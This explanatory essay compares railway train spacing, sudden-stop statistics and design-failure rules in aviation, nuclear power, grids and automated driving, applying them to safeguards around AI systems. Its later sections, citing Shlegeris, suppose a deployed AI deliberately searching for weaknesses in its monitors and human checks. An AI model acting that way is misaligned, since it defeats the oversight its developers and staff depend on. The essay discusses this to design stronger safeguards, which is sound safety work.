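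In Rail Engineer, the signal engineer Ian Mitchell judged virtual coupling technically feasible but thought the safety case would be difficult. He thought the greatest practical challenge was probably getting trains into and out of a convoy. He also questioned whether shorter gaps on open track would let a railway run more trains.

### Stations and junctions

We can check Mitchell's doubt with the earlier example. If every train stops at the same platform for 30 seconds and then pulls away at 1 m/s², each takes about 14 seconds to move its own length and clear the platform. After one second for reaction, the next train can begin its normal braking, which takes 20 seconds. The headway at the station is therefore 65 seconds, four times the headway on open track.

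Relative spacing saves very little of this. Once the departing train has moved 60 metres, it would need another 40 metres to stop, even braking at 1.5 m/s². The following train can count on those 40 metres and start braking about three seconds earlier, which reduces the headway to 62 seconds. The 30-second stop and the 20 seconds of braking stay the same.

When successive trains take different routes, there may be no saving, because the second train must stay its full braking distance from the points until they have locked. If the points take 10 seconds to lock, the headway is 26 seconds under either rule.

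| Location | Brick-wall criterion | Relative spacing | Extra trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 16 s | 9.3 s | 71% |
| Station with one platform | 65 s | 62 s | 5% |
| Junction where the points must move | 26 s | 26 s | None |

A line can carry only as many trains as its most restrictive location allows. With this station on the route, relative spacing would raise capacity only from about 55 to 58 trains an hour, even though the gain on open track is much larger.

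Gill and Sadler found that station stops usually set the minimum headway on metros, although the track layout at a terminus sometimes does. In their simulation of one station, moving-block signalling reduced the minimum time between trains to about 85 seconds, from about 108 with a conventional fixed-block system. Both systems satisfied the brick-wall criterion, so the improvement came from knowing more precisely where the trains were and how much distance they needed to stop.

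Woodland (2004), in *Optimisation of Automatic Train Protection Systems*, used modelling to show that moving blocks increased capacity by up to 34 per cent on main lines and 5.6 per cent on metros. Relative spacing added at most another 3 per cent on main lines and 5 per cent on metros, but significantly increased collision risk. Woodland concluded that this risk appeared to undermine the case for relative spacing. Emery's gain of three paths on top of 16 is much larger, but it applies to trains running at 300 km/h without stopping.

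A main-line railway can build more platforms so that one stopped train doesn't hold up the next. But trains need points to reach different platforms, and Mitchell notes that points fail far more often than trains derail. A convoy would therefore have to spread out before every junction where its trains took different routes. Emery's scheme avoids some of this spreading out on high-speed lines, where it leaves more than 30 seconds to move the points before the second train has to slow down.

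The same check is worth making before a developer reduces a margin around an AI system. If staff need a day to review the system's work, reducing the margin so that it finishes an hour sooner will increase risk and add little useful output.

Where braking distance limits capacity, better brakes can increase it without relaxing the criterion. *Practical Safety Considerations for Short Headway Automated Transit Systems* identifies better emergency brakes as the most important factor in reducing safe headways. In Woodland's model, moving blocks combined with better braking and better grip between wheel and rail increased capacity by 45 per cent on main lines and 16 per cent on metros. That is about 8 and 10 per cent more capacity, respectively, than moving blocks alone, two to three times what relative spacing added. At the station in the example, increasing the normal braking rate from 1 to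 1.2 m/s² would cut the headway to about 62 seconds, the same as with relative spacing.

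## How likely a sudden stop is, and what a smaller gap would do

The case for running trains closer together is that they hardly ever stop dead. Accident records show roughly how often trains stop abnormally fast. Simple mechanics can then be used to calculate how fast a following train would hit the one ahead if the gap were too short.

### Counting abnormal stops

Kim, Schmid and colleagues, in *Closer Running* (2019), estimated the rate of sudden stops in Britain with an event tree, a diagram that starts from one situation and branches at each point where the outcome could differ. Their tree branches at four points. A train may or may not hit an obstruction. If it does, it may push the obstruction aside. If it can't, the impact may or may not affect its speed. Finally, the train may stop in its normal braking distance or in a shorter one. A British standard sets a minimum braking distance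 for each speed to protect wheels and track from damage. Kim and colleagues counted any shorter stop as abnormal because a following train might not be able to match it.

The study's first branch uses national statistics for 2011 to 2016, which record 2,416 strikes in five years. Animals account for 1,456 of these, other objects for 950 and road vehicles away from level crossings for 10. Passenger trains ran about 514 million kilometres a year, so a strike occurred roughly once every 1.08 million train-kilometres. The later branches rely mainly on accident reports from 2006 to 2016, which the study sorted into eleven categories. One of these, cargo fallen from other trains, contained no collisions.

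| Obstruction | Strikes analysed | Abnormal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Landslides | 7 | 4 |
| Debris or rubbish | 3 | 2 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 |
| Engineering plant | 3 | 1 |
| Animals | 1,456 | 0 |
| Vandalism | 108 | 0 |
| Fallen trees, road vehicles, engineering materials and broken infrastructure | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,587** | **8** |

The study used these figures to calculate a rate of one abnormal stop per 10.6 million train-kilometres. The average British passenger travels about 990 kilometres a year by rail, so would experience one roughly every 10,600 years. Kim and colleagues placed that risk in the negligible or tolerable range.

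### Checking the rate

A risk that is negligible for one passenger may still be substantial for a network. Multiplying the published rate by 514 million train-kilometres, which Kim and colleagues did not do, gives about 48 abnormal stops a year. Their table lists only eight in about ten years, or 0.8 a year, so the published rate is about 60 times too high for their data.

Most of the discrepancy seems to come from averaging. Giving every category equal weight at each branch almost exactly reproduces the published figure of about 10 per cent of all strikes ending in an abnormal stop. This method gives one collision with snow as much weight as 1,456 collisions with animals. If each strike counts equally, the share is 8 in 1,587, or 0.5 per cent.

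The remaining factor of three comes from the number of strikes. The national statistics give about 483 a year, whereas 1,587 over a decade is 159 a year. The table also mixes periods, since its 1,456 animal strikes are exactly the national total for five years.

The direct count of 0.8 a year is a better estimate, but still rough. With only eight events, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 1.6 a year. Some events are also missing. The tree starts with an obstruction, so it leaves out trains that derail because a wheel or rail breaks, and the statistics on road vehicles exclude level crossings. Kim and colleagues also left out a 2008 collision at Barrow upon Soar because they said it was outside their period, but that period was 2006 to 2016. Including the missing events could raise the estimate considerably, but dozens of such stops a year would be hard to overlook.

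On the direct count, the average passenger would experience an abnormal stop once in about 650,000 years, while the network would have one every 15 months. A railway deciding how closely to run its trains has to use the network figure. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction, warning that a single catastrophic collision caused by closer running would lead to very high claims and badly damage the railway's reputation.

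### How abrupt the stops were

An abnormal stop in the study is not necessarily anything like hitting a brick wall. At Merstham, a train that hit a landslide at 70 mph stopped in 320 metres, when the standard's minimum was 351. At St Bees the distances were 121 and 156 metres. Only at Bargoed did a train stop in a small fraction of the minimum, 15 metres instead of 76. (The fourth landslide, at Falls of Cruachan, has no recorded stopping distance in the study.)

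These differences matter because relative spacing normally includes a safety margin. A margin of 100 metres would have covered the shortfall in all three cases, provided the following train reacted immediately and braked as well as the standard assumes. It would have been too small for the collision with snow in Summit Tunnel, where the train stopped in 145 metres less than its minimum braking distance.

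The best-known sudden stops also vary a great deal. The rates below are averages calculated from each train's speed and stopping distance.

| Accident | Speed | Distance to stop | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Belt Bridge, 2019 | 120 km/h | 450 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| Merstham | 113 km/h | 320 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| Barrow upon Soar, 2008 | 104 km/h | 170 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| Bargoed | 48 km/h | 15 m | 6 m/s² |
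| Eschede, 1998 (rear of train) | 200 km/h | Under about 200 m | Over 7 m/s² |

At Eschede, a broken wheel derailed a high-speed train, and the third carriage struck a road bridge, which fell on the carriages behind, according to DW's *Germany recalls the Eschede train disaster* (2018). The accident killed 101 people. The front power car stayed on the track and stopped about two kilometres later, and the first carriages came to rest about 300 metres past the bridge, according to *ICE 1 crash at Eschede, 3rd June 1998*. Emery's description of a stop within a couple of metres therefore applies to only part of the train.

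For a following train, the important distance is how far the tail of the train ahead moves before stopping. At Eschede, the rear carriages folded up against the fallen bridge, so the tail could have moved no farther than their combined length, roughly 200 metres. A train braking at 1 m/s² from the same speed needs more than 1,500 metres. For a train following at relative braking distance, this would have been close to a brick-wall stop.

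The train at Barrow upon Soar had more room to stop. A tipper lorry with its body raised had knocked a footbridge onto the line, and a two-car train hit the debris at 104 km/h. RAIB's *Collision of a train with a demolished footbridge, Barrow upon Soar* (2008) records that the leading wheels derailed and the train ran on for 170 metres. The driver, the guard and one passenger went to hospital, and all three were out by the next day. A second train 100 metres behind would have hit the first at about 63 km/h, even if it had immediately braked at 1 m/s². RAIB thought the first train's brake discs had probably prevented a worse accident by catching against the rails and keeping the derailed wheels roughly in line. Otherwise the train might have struck a road bridge, as the train at Eschede did.

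The Great Belt accident does not belong in this group, although Kim and colleagues cite it as an example. A lorry trailer blew partly off a freight train on the Danish bridge and hit an oncoming passenger train, killing eight people. Denmark's accident investigation board, Havarikommissionen, found in *Lyntog L 210 kollideret med sættevognstrailer fra godstog G 9233 på Storebæltsbroen* (2019) that the passenger train ran on for about 450 metres with the trailer wedged in its front carriage. It slowed at about the rate of an ordinary emergency stop. Kim and colleagues thought that a train following at less than its braking distance would unavoidably have hit it. But a following train that reacted within a second and braked at 1 m/s² would have needed a gap of only about 140 metres, assuming wreckage on the track did not derail it.

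Even a serious derailment can end gradually. The express that derailed at Hatfield in 2000 was travelling at 185 km/h and ran on for another kilometre, according to Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. Brick-wall stops are therefore rarer than derailments, and seem to need an obstacle heavy enough to stop the train, such as a bridge or a large landslide.

### Impact speed

If the train ahead does stop instantly, the speed of the collision depends on how much of its braking distance the following train has. Suppose the follower is travelling at speed v and brakes at a steady rate a. Its full braking distance is v²/2a. If the gap is a fraction f of that distance, its speed u on impact is given by:

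u² = v² − 2a × f × (v²/2a) = v²(1 − f)

so u = v√(1 − f).

With half the gap, a train travelling at 200 km/h would hit at 141 km/h (71 per cent of its original speed). With 90 per cent of the gap, it would still hit at 63 km/h (32 per cent). Braking removes little speed over the early part of the distance because the train covers that part quickly. The train's energy falls in proportion to the distance, however, so braking over half the gap halves the energy of the impact.

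The formula assumes that the brakes come on immediately. *Fundamentals of Personal Rapid Transit* (Irving, Bernstein and colleagues, 1978) gives a fuller version, which first subtracts from the gap the distance covered before braking begins. A train travelling at 20 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s² needs 200 metres to stop. With a 100-metre gap and no delay, its impact speed would be 14.1 m/s. A one-second delay uses up 20 of those metres and raises the impact speed to 15.5 m/s.

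By the same calculation, a cabin in the Cabintaxi tests travelling at 10 m/s with a half-second gap would have been five metres behind the one ahead. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it would have hit a stopped cabin at 7.7 m/s. Irving and colleagues report that the designers initially allowed an impact at 4 m/s and considered allowing up to 8 m/s for shorter headways. This is hard to reconcile with the German-American study by Hobbs and colleagues, whose longer spacing would have prevented the collision. The designers may have considered different standards at different times.

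### The danger of an intermediate gap

Shortening the gap does not always make a collision worse. If the train ahead slows abruptly but does not stop at once, a train close behind hits it before their speeds differ much. A train farther back may still be travelling fast when it reaches the first train, which by then has stopped.

The table shows this for two trains at 72 km/h. The follower takes one second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². In the middle column the leading train derails and slows at 3 m/s², and in the last it stops instantly. The speeds listed are the difference between the two trains' speeds when they collide.

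| Gap | Leader slows at 3 m/s² | Leader stops instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 17 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 20 m | 33 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 50 m | 51 km/h | 66 km/h |
| 87 m | 41 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 140 m | 19 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 220 m | No collision | No collision |

When the leader slows at 3 m/s², the worst collision happens at a gap of about 50 metres. A train 5 metres behind hits much more gently, and one about 154 metres or more behind stops in time. If the railway assumes that the leader can never slow faster than 1.5 m/s², relative spacing gives a gap of 87 metres, and the follower still hits the leader hard enough to cause damage.

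Hinman and Pitts reached a similar conclusion about automated transit in 1973. *Practical Safety Considerations for Short Headway Automated Transit Systems* suggests that very short headways might be safe if vehicles could avoid gaps of about their stopping distance. Irving and colleagues give an example in which a failed vehicle skids to a halt and the one behind, on worn tyres, brakes slightly less well. They collide at 7 feet per second if the gap is 5 feet, and at 14.5 feet per second if the gap is 30 feet and the line speed is high enough.

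Mitchell applied the argument to full-size trains in Rail Engineer by comparing a convoy with two trains coupled together. If the coupled train derails, everyone on board is in the accident from the start. In a convoy, the second train has a chance of stopping. If it is following very closely, the impact may be mild enough for the couplers and crash structures to absorb, leaving the passengers no worse off than in one long train. But if it hits the wreck while moving much faster than it, more people are likely to die than if the trains had been coupled.

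This argument fails when the leading train hits something that does not move. As the last column shows, a close follower then hits at almost full speed, and every metre of extra gap beyond the reaction distance helps. For small cabins, Irving and colleagues argued that people in the first cabin would hit the obstruction at full speed whatever the spacing, so designers would need to protect them with crushable bumpers and air bags, and the same equipment would protect people in the second cabin. They believed it could prevent serious injury at up to 50 mph. This protection would be much harder to rely on in a railway, because many passengers stand, trains are much heavier and some travel several times as fast.

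Trains also have to join and leave a convoy. Closing from 154 metres to 5 at a relative speed of 2 m/s takes about 75 seconds, and if the leader derailed at any point in that time, the follower would hit it. Separating before a junction takes just as long. To benefit from very close running, a railway would have to make these changes rarely or at lower speeds.

### Harm avoided and capacity lost

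These pieces allow a rough comparison between the harm a full gap prevents and the trains it costs. The expected harm avoided each year is:

r × K × p × H

- r is the number of abnormal stops per train-kilometre.
- K is the number of train-kilometres run each year with another train close behind.
- p is the probability that the second train hits the first after such a stop.
- H is the harm done by one collision.

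The British figures show that r is uncertain. p depends on the gap and on how abruptly trains stop, and K might be much larger on a railway with few stations and junctions than on one whose convoys keep breaking up. H varies most. Near Bedford in June 2026, a train hit another that had stopped after an emergency brake application without hitting anything itself. The second train had passed a red signal at 58 mph, which a longer gap between signals might not have prevented. White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* reports one death and more than 160 injuries among about 257 people on board. At higher speeds or in fuller trains, the toll could be many times greater.

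Suppose a railway runs 10 million train-kilometres a year with another train following at relative braking distance. Suppose also that half of all abnormal stops lead to a collision and that each collision kills ten people. Evans and Addison (2009), in *Interactions between Rail and Road Safety in Great Britain*, cite an official 2003 value of about £1.31 million for preventing a death. Woodland's upper limit of 3 per cent extra main-line capacity would give this railway 300,000 extra train-kilometres a year.

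| | Published rate | Rate from the direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal stops | 0.94 a year | One in 64 years |
| Expected deaths a year | 4.7 | 0.08 |
| Value of those deaths | £6.2 million | £0.1 million |
| Cost in lives per extra train-kilometre | £21 | £0.34 |

At £21 per train-kilometre, the railway would probably do better to keep the full gap. At 34 pence, closer running could be worthwhile if the control system were cheap enough. The table leaves out injuries, damage and the closure of the line, so the true cost is higher at either rate. Assuming that half the stops lead to a collision may be too pessimistic, because a modest margin would have covered most of the landslides.

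The decision therefore depends on r, and two readings of the same study give estimates of r that differ by a factor of 60, even with years of records from a national network. An AI developer estimating how often a monitor will miss everything would usually have much less data. If the decision changes from keeping the margin to dropping it within the plausible range of r, the calculation has not settled it. Some industries avoid this problem by requiring designs to survive certain failures however unlikely they are.

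### Passengers who drive instead

A safety margin can cause harm elsewhere. If a railway runs fewer trains to keep them farther apart, some of the people it can't carry will travel by road, where they are more likely to die. A full accounting would subtract those deaths from the ones the margin prevents.

Evans and Addison estimated the size of this effect for Britain, using figures from around 2000. Per kilometre, car travel killed about ten times as many travellers as rail. But rail passengers also have to get to and from stations, and walking accounted for 65 per cent of their risk over the whole journey. From door to door, the car was only a little over twice as dangerous as rail. Moving a billion journeys from rail to car would cause about 98 extra deaths, counting pedestrians and others as well as travellers.

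In the example, the 300,000 extra train-kilometres might each carry 100 passengers, which is about 600,000 journeys of average length. If all the passengers would otherwise have driven, the extra trains would prevent about 0.06 road deaths a year. That is nearly as many as the 0.08 deaths expected from closer running on the direct count, but far fewer than the 4.7 expected on the published rate. The actual benefit would be smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have crowded onto other trains or not travelled.

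The cost of a safety measure can have the same effect as lost capacity if it raises fares. Evans and Addison calculated that a 5 per cent rise in fares would move about 15 million journeys a year to cars and, at the fatality rates they used, cause about one and a half extra deaths. They concluded that this hardly matters for most sensible rail safety measures, whose benefits are much larger. But for very expensive measures, the extra road deaths could be of the same order as the lives saved on the railway.

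People often cite the speed restrictions that followed the Hatfield derailment as a precaution that may have led to deaths. A broken rail had caused the derailment, which killed four people. The infrastructure company feared that hundreds of miles of track had the same defect, and it immediately imposed blanket speed restrictions. RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield* says that more than two years of rail replacement followed and that passengers took many years to return fully. Railway Gazette observed at the time that the disruption was driving customers back to the roads, where more than twice as many people died each day as had died at Hatfield.

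That comparison gives the total number of road deaths, most of which would have happened anyway. At Evans and Addison's rates, about 41 million journeys, roughly 4 per cent of a year's rail journeys, would have had to move from rail to car to cause four more deaths. A shift of that size is plausible over two years of disruption, but it would have to be weighed against the derailments that the restrictions prevented, which nobody can count.

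## Which failures other industries require a design to survive

Accident rates for rare failures are uncertain, so regulators in other industries often start by specifying a failure that every design must survive. Aviation, nuclear power, electricity grids and automated driving have each chosen a different one.

### Aviation: any single part

The American rule for airliner systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, is strictest about catastrophic failures, those that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such an outcome must be extremely improbable, and it must not result from a single failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Under the same guidance, manufacturers must assume that any one part fails during any flight, "regardless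 of its probability", and show that the result is not catastrophic.

Manufacturers therefore cannot use a good reliability record to justify a part whose failure would crash the aircraft. Such a record would also be hard to compile, since 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than 330 years to complete a billion hours. The FAA makes an exception for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not occur, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for the exception. Separate rules cover a few cases, such as an engine rotor bursting out of its casing.

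The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. For example, two pumps that draw power from the same cable will both stop if that cable breaks.

*System Safety Assessments* (August 2024) put the ban on catastrophic single failures back into the FAA's general rule. The agency had dropped the ban by mistake in 1970, although manufacturers kept applying it. The main change concerned latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen, such as the faulty sander at Talerddig. An aircraft with a latent failure may fly for weeks with one working safeguard where its designers intended two. In 1991 a Lauda Air jet crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft on the runway, deployed in flight. The deployment took only two failures, one of them latent, so the FAA ordered a third lock.

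The amended rule sets two limits where a further safeguard is impractical. The probability that the latent failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. If it is present, the probability of a catastrophe must not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours to meet the first limit. A design that only just meets both limits would still be ten times over the overall limit of 1 in a billion, because multiplying the two gives 1 in 100 million.

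Manufacturers can avoid part of this work, including some analysis, by assuming that the latent failure has already happened and treating the component as fully failed. If the aircraft still meets its safety targets with the probability of that failure set to 1, they do not have to eliminate the failure or shorten the time it stays hidden.

The FAA treats jammed flight controls similarly. The old rule let manufacturers argue that a jam was extremely improbable, but they could rarely show it. They must now assume that a jam happens, and any further failures that could bring the aircraft down must have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. For a jam just before touchdown, when the crew has no time to recover, manufacturers only have to reduce the risk as far as practical.

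The FAA estimates that the amendment costs manufacturers little or nothing, because they already had to meet nearly identical European rules. That estimate leaves out the much larger cost of the duplicate equipment every airliner carries.

The rule allows far more optimistic assumptions about people. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of crew error. Manufacturers may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. An AI developer who counts on staff to act on every alarm is making the same assumption, often about people who lack the training airlines give their pilots.

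### Nuclear power: the largest pipe

Reactor designers assume that the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system breaks instantly and completely, so that water pours from both ends. They also apply the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. The emergency cooling system must therefore protect the core after this break even when one of its own components has failed.

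The pipe break closely resembles the railway's brick wall because it is instant, total and extremely rare. *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Department of Energy, traces the assumption to the early 1970s, when engineers had almost no operating experience and understood much less about how cracks grow. They reasoned that a plant able to survive a complete break could survive any realistic one.

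Weaver and colleagues found no such break in more than 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. They estimate that protecting against one costs hundreds of millions of dollars over a reactor's lifetime. They argue that the ductile steel in these pipes would leak detectably long before it broke, and they want regulators to stop treating the complete break as a design event.

The operating record alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If an event has not happened in *n* years, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* a year, the usual 95 per cent upper limit. For 20,000 reactor-years, that is 1.5 in 10,000 a year. Weaver and colleagues cite 1 in 100,000 a year as the usual threshold below which an event is no longer considered credible. The record alone could support that figure only after about 300,000 reactor-years without a break.

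The case for dropping the complete break therefore depends on the science of how steel cracks and on probability models built from it. Both may be right, but they rely on inspectors finding damage in time. In 1986 an 18-inch feedwater pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia and killed four workers. Corrosion had thinned its wall from half an inch to as little as a twentieth of an inch. The pipe was outside the reactor's own cooling system, so the accident does not contradict the record, but it shows how far a pipe can deteriorate before anyone acts.

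The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been trying to relax the requirement for two decades. Its proposal, *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005), would have set a smaller "transition break size" based on risk. Designers would have kept the strict analysis for breaks up to that size and used less pessimistic assumptions for larger ones. The NRC revised the proposal in 2009, but designs still had to survive a complete break when Weaver and colleagues wrote.

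The NRC had attached two conditions worth copying. The first would have required each operator to show that the NRC's estimates of how often pipes break, which were industry averages, applied to its own plant. The second, outlined in *Risk-Informing Rules on Large Break Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, would have required an operator to bring its plant back into compliance if later estimates no longer justified the plant's changes.

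In 2026 the NRC proposed a broader revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would use "data-backed thresholds" to decide which events a design must cover in full, and would let designers depart from the general design criteria without seeking an exemption. The NRC expects the whole package, including changes to siting and licence renewal, to save itself and the industry a net $1.86 billion.

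### Electricity grids: any one element

Grid operators follow a rule called N-1. A grid with N major elements, such as power lines, transformers and generating units, must be able to lose any one of them and keep running with the rest inside their safe limits.

The rule reduces usable capacity, as keeping a full braking distance between trains does on a railway. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). Operators can send only 1,000 MW over the pair, because if one line fails, the other must carry everything. With three such lines they can send 2,000 MW, so the reserve falls from half the capacity to a third.

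On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The lost load was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The collapse took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that cut their output rapidly or disconnected. The panel described the event as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first ever due to excessive voltage.

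The final sequence in ENTSO-E's press briefing (2026) starts with the loss of 355 MW near Granada. That is about 1.4 per cent of the load Spain was about to lose, and much less than the loss of a large nuclear unit, which N-1 would normally cover. But N-1 assumes that everything else stays connected. When voltage rises too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can raise the voltage further. Even some rooftop solar units disconnected this way, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing.

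A stricter rule requiring the grid to survive any two or three losses might not have helped, because high voltage could disconnect far more than three generators. N-1 also tests the loss of an element, whereas part of the trouble in Spain was equipment that stayed connected but didn't control voltage well enough. N-1 is still useful for the isolated breakdowns that engineers designed it to cover.

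### Road vehicles: hard braking

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated cars, introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rule for following another car assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, but not that it stops instantly. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum gap, which in slightly simpler notation is:

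d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

- d is the gap between the cars, or zero if the result is negative.
- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the lowest rate at which the rear car will then brake.
- B is the highest rate at which the front car might brake.

Like the safe braking model for trains, the formula accounts for unwanted acceleration. The brick-wall criterion would remove the last term, the front car's stopping distance.

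Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The minimum gap under RSS is 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25, or about 55 metres. Under the brick-wall criterion it would be about 111 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,800 cars an hour at the RSS spacing and 930 at the brick-wall spacing.

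If the front car did stop dead, the rear car would hit it at about 85 km/h. RSS accepts this possibility because it aims to guarantee only that an automated car never causes an accident, and a car that kept the required gap would not be to blame. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between drivers, but it is less suitable for an AI developer whose main concern is how much harm occurs.

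### How many failures, how severe and how likely

The rules differ in how many failures they combine, whether they assume a component fails totally or partly, and whether they let designers ignore improbable failures.

| Rule | Failures assumed together | Severity | Probability cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway brick wall | Train ahead stops; following train loses some braking | Total ahead, partial behind | None for the train ahead |
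| Airliner systems | Any one failure, and any combination above the cut-off | Loss of function or malfunction | Only for combinations: one in a billion per flight hour |
| Reactor cooling | Largest pipe breaks; one safety component fails | Total | None for the pipe, though the NRC has proposed one |
| Electricity grid (N-1) | One element disconnects | Total | None for a single element |
| RSS | Front car brakes hard; rear car responds late and brakes weakly | Partial | None stated, but the chosen braking rates have a similar effect |

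Each additional failure a design must survive increases the margin it needs, as the Cabintaxi figures showed. Reactor designers accept the larger margin for a pipe break combined with another failure because a pipe break is when the emergency cooling is needed.

Total failure is easier to specify than partial failure because it requires no data on how well a component performs. A designer who assumes partial failure has to justify a number, and that number affects the margin. In the RSS example, raising the front car's assumed maximum braking rate from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the gap from 55 to 66 metres. If nobody can measure the equivalent rate for an AI safeguard, a partial-failure assumption may be little more than a guess. It can still be the right choice where assuming total failure would leave no workable design.

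A designer who ignores failures below a chosen probability also needs evidence that they are that rare. As a quick check, the 3/*n* calculation lets a developer who has run 3,000 independent trials without a failure claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, provided the trials resemble real use. Those trials are not enough to justify ignoring a failure on the grounds that its rate is below 1 in 1,000,000.

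### Random, common-cause and deliberate failures

Random failures, such as a worn bearing or a broken wire, happen at rates that designers can predict from past records if the equipment and conditions stay the same. When the failures are independent, designers can multiply their probabilities, so two checks that each miss 1 fault in 100 will both miss about 1 in 10,000.

Common-cause failures make that multiplication wrong. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a weakness that both share, both checks will miss the same fault about once in 900 times, not once in 10,000. Adding a third check with the same weakness would barely help, because all three would still miss the same fault at least once in 1,000 times. The designer would do better to replace one check with a different kind, as the wet leaves at Salisbury and the high voltage in Spain suggest.

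Deliberate failures depend on someone's choice. If one of a building's 1,000 doors is unlocked, a passer-by who tries one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in, but a burglar with time to try them all will always get in. The proportion of unlocked doors predicts only the passer-by's chance.

For the same reason, past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks. A building may have had no burglaries because its locks are good, or because no burglar has yet had a reason to try them. Attackers also learn, so a defence that stopped the last hundred attempts may fail every time once someone finds a way round it. The FAA avoids this problem in its system safety calculations by excluding sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider. An AI developer cannot make the same exclusion if the system itself might be looking for weaknesses in its safeguards.

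### The argument over worst-case thinking

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, which people often confuse. The strongest applies when something is "optimizing against" the designer. If ten capable people check the proposed actions of an AI system that is trying to cause harm, the system will probably find a harmful action they miss. Because it is searching for such actions, it can find one even though they are a tiny share of everything it could do.

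Shlegeris contrasted this with the training process that produces the system. Training might produce a harmful system by chance, but it is not aimed at producing one. If half the systems it could produce were safe, the developer would have a 50 per cent chance of getting a safe one. A developer should therefore ask how common harmful systems are among the possible results of training. Once a harmful system is running, the developer should instead ask whether there is any gap it could exploit.

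Other reasons to assume the worst case apply even without an adversary. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, though this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A designer may also decide to prevent each of a hundred unlikely failures, because it is not so unlikely that at least one of them will happen. One comment on the essay added that the worst case is often much easier to analyse than a realistic one.

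The best objection to the adversary argument is that it has no limit. A sufficiently capable opponent could defeat every safeguard, and the designer would be like an engineer sizing the gap for a train with no brakes. Shlegeris's argument allows for this objection, since it fails if nothing is selecting for harmful actions or if those actions are too hard for the adversary to find. The designer therefore has to state what the system can see, do and work out. The worst-case assumption still holds within those limits, but the designer needs evidence for them, and more capable systems may exceed them.

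In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) objected to worst-case thinking as a whole. Writing mainly about terrorism, Schneier argued that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. This considers only half of the tradeoff, because it ignores how unlikely the outcome is and what people give up to prevent it. Schneier also called worst-case thinking a trick for justifying what someone already believes, and thought that anyone proposing a change should have to justify it.

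Much of this is right. "Assume total failure" can become an excuse for never working out what the assumption requires us to give up, and someone can always imagine a worse failure. But a designer can plan for a failure without expecting it. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, distinguishes when to expect things to go badly from when to focus on cases where they do. Reactor designers must plan for the largest pipe breaking even though they don't expect it to, and the rule doesn't require them to prepare for every disaster they can imagine.

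Schneier's appeal to probability is also weaker when the probability is as uncertain as the rate of sudden train stops. His point about what a margin sacrifices still holds, because a developer can usually estimate how much useful work would be lost even when nobody can estimate the chance of failure. Releasing a new AI system or removing a safeguard is a change, so by Schneier's own standard the burden of proof would fall on the developer proposing it.

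### Choosing the design failure

A designer can combine these lessons in the following order.

1. **Name the harm.** Decide what must not happen, and what must still work after the failure to prevent it.
2. **List the safeguards.** For each one, work out what happens if it does nothing, if it works badly, and if it wrongly reports that all is well.
3. **Group the ones that could fail together.** Look for shared power, software, training data, suppliers and staff. Unless there is evidence that two safeguards are independent, count them as one.
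4. **Ask whether anything could cause the failure on purpose.** If so, set past failure rates aside. State what the adversary can see and do, and assume that it finds any weakness within reach.
5. **Check any probability cut-off.** For accidental failures, compare the cut-off with 3 divided by the number of relevant failure-free trials. If the trials cannot support it and no well-tested physical or technical argument fills the gap, assume that the failure happens.
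6. **Calculate the margin and its cost.** Start with the total failure of one group. Add another failure if the same event could cause it, or if it could stay hidden until the first one happens.
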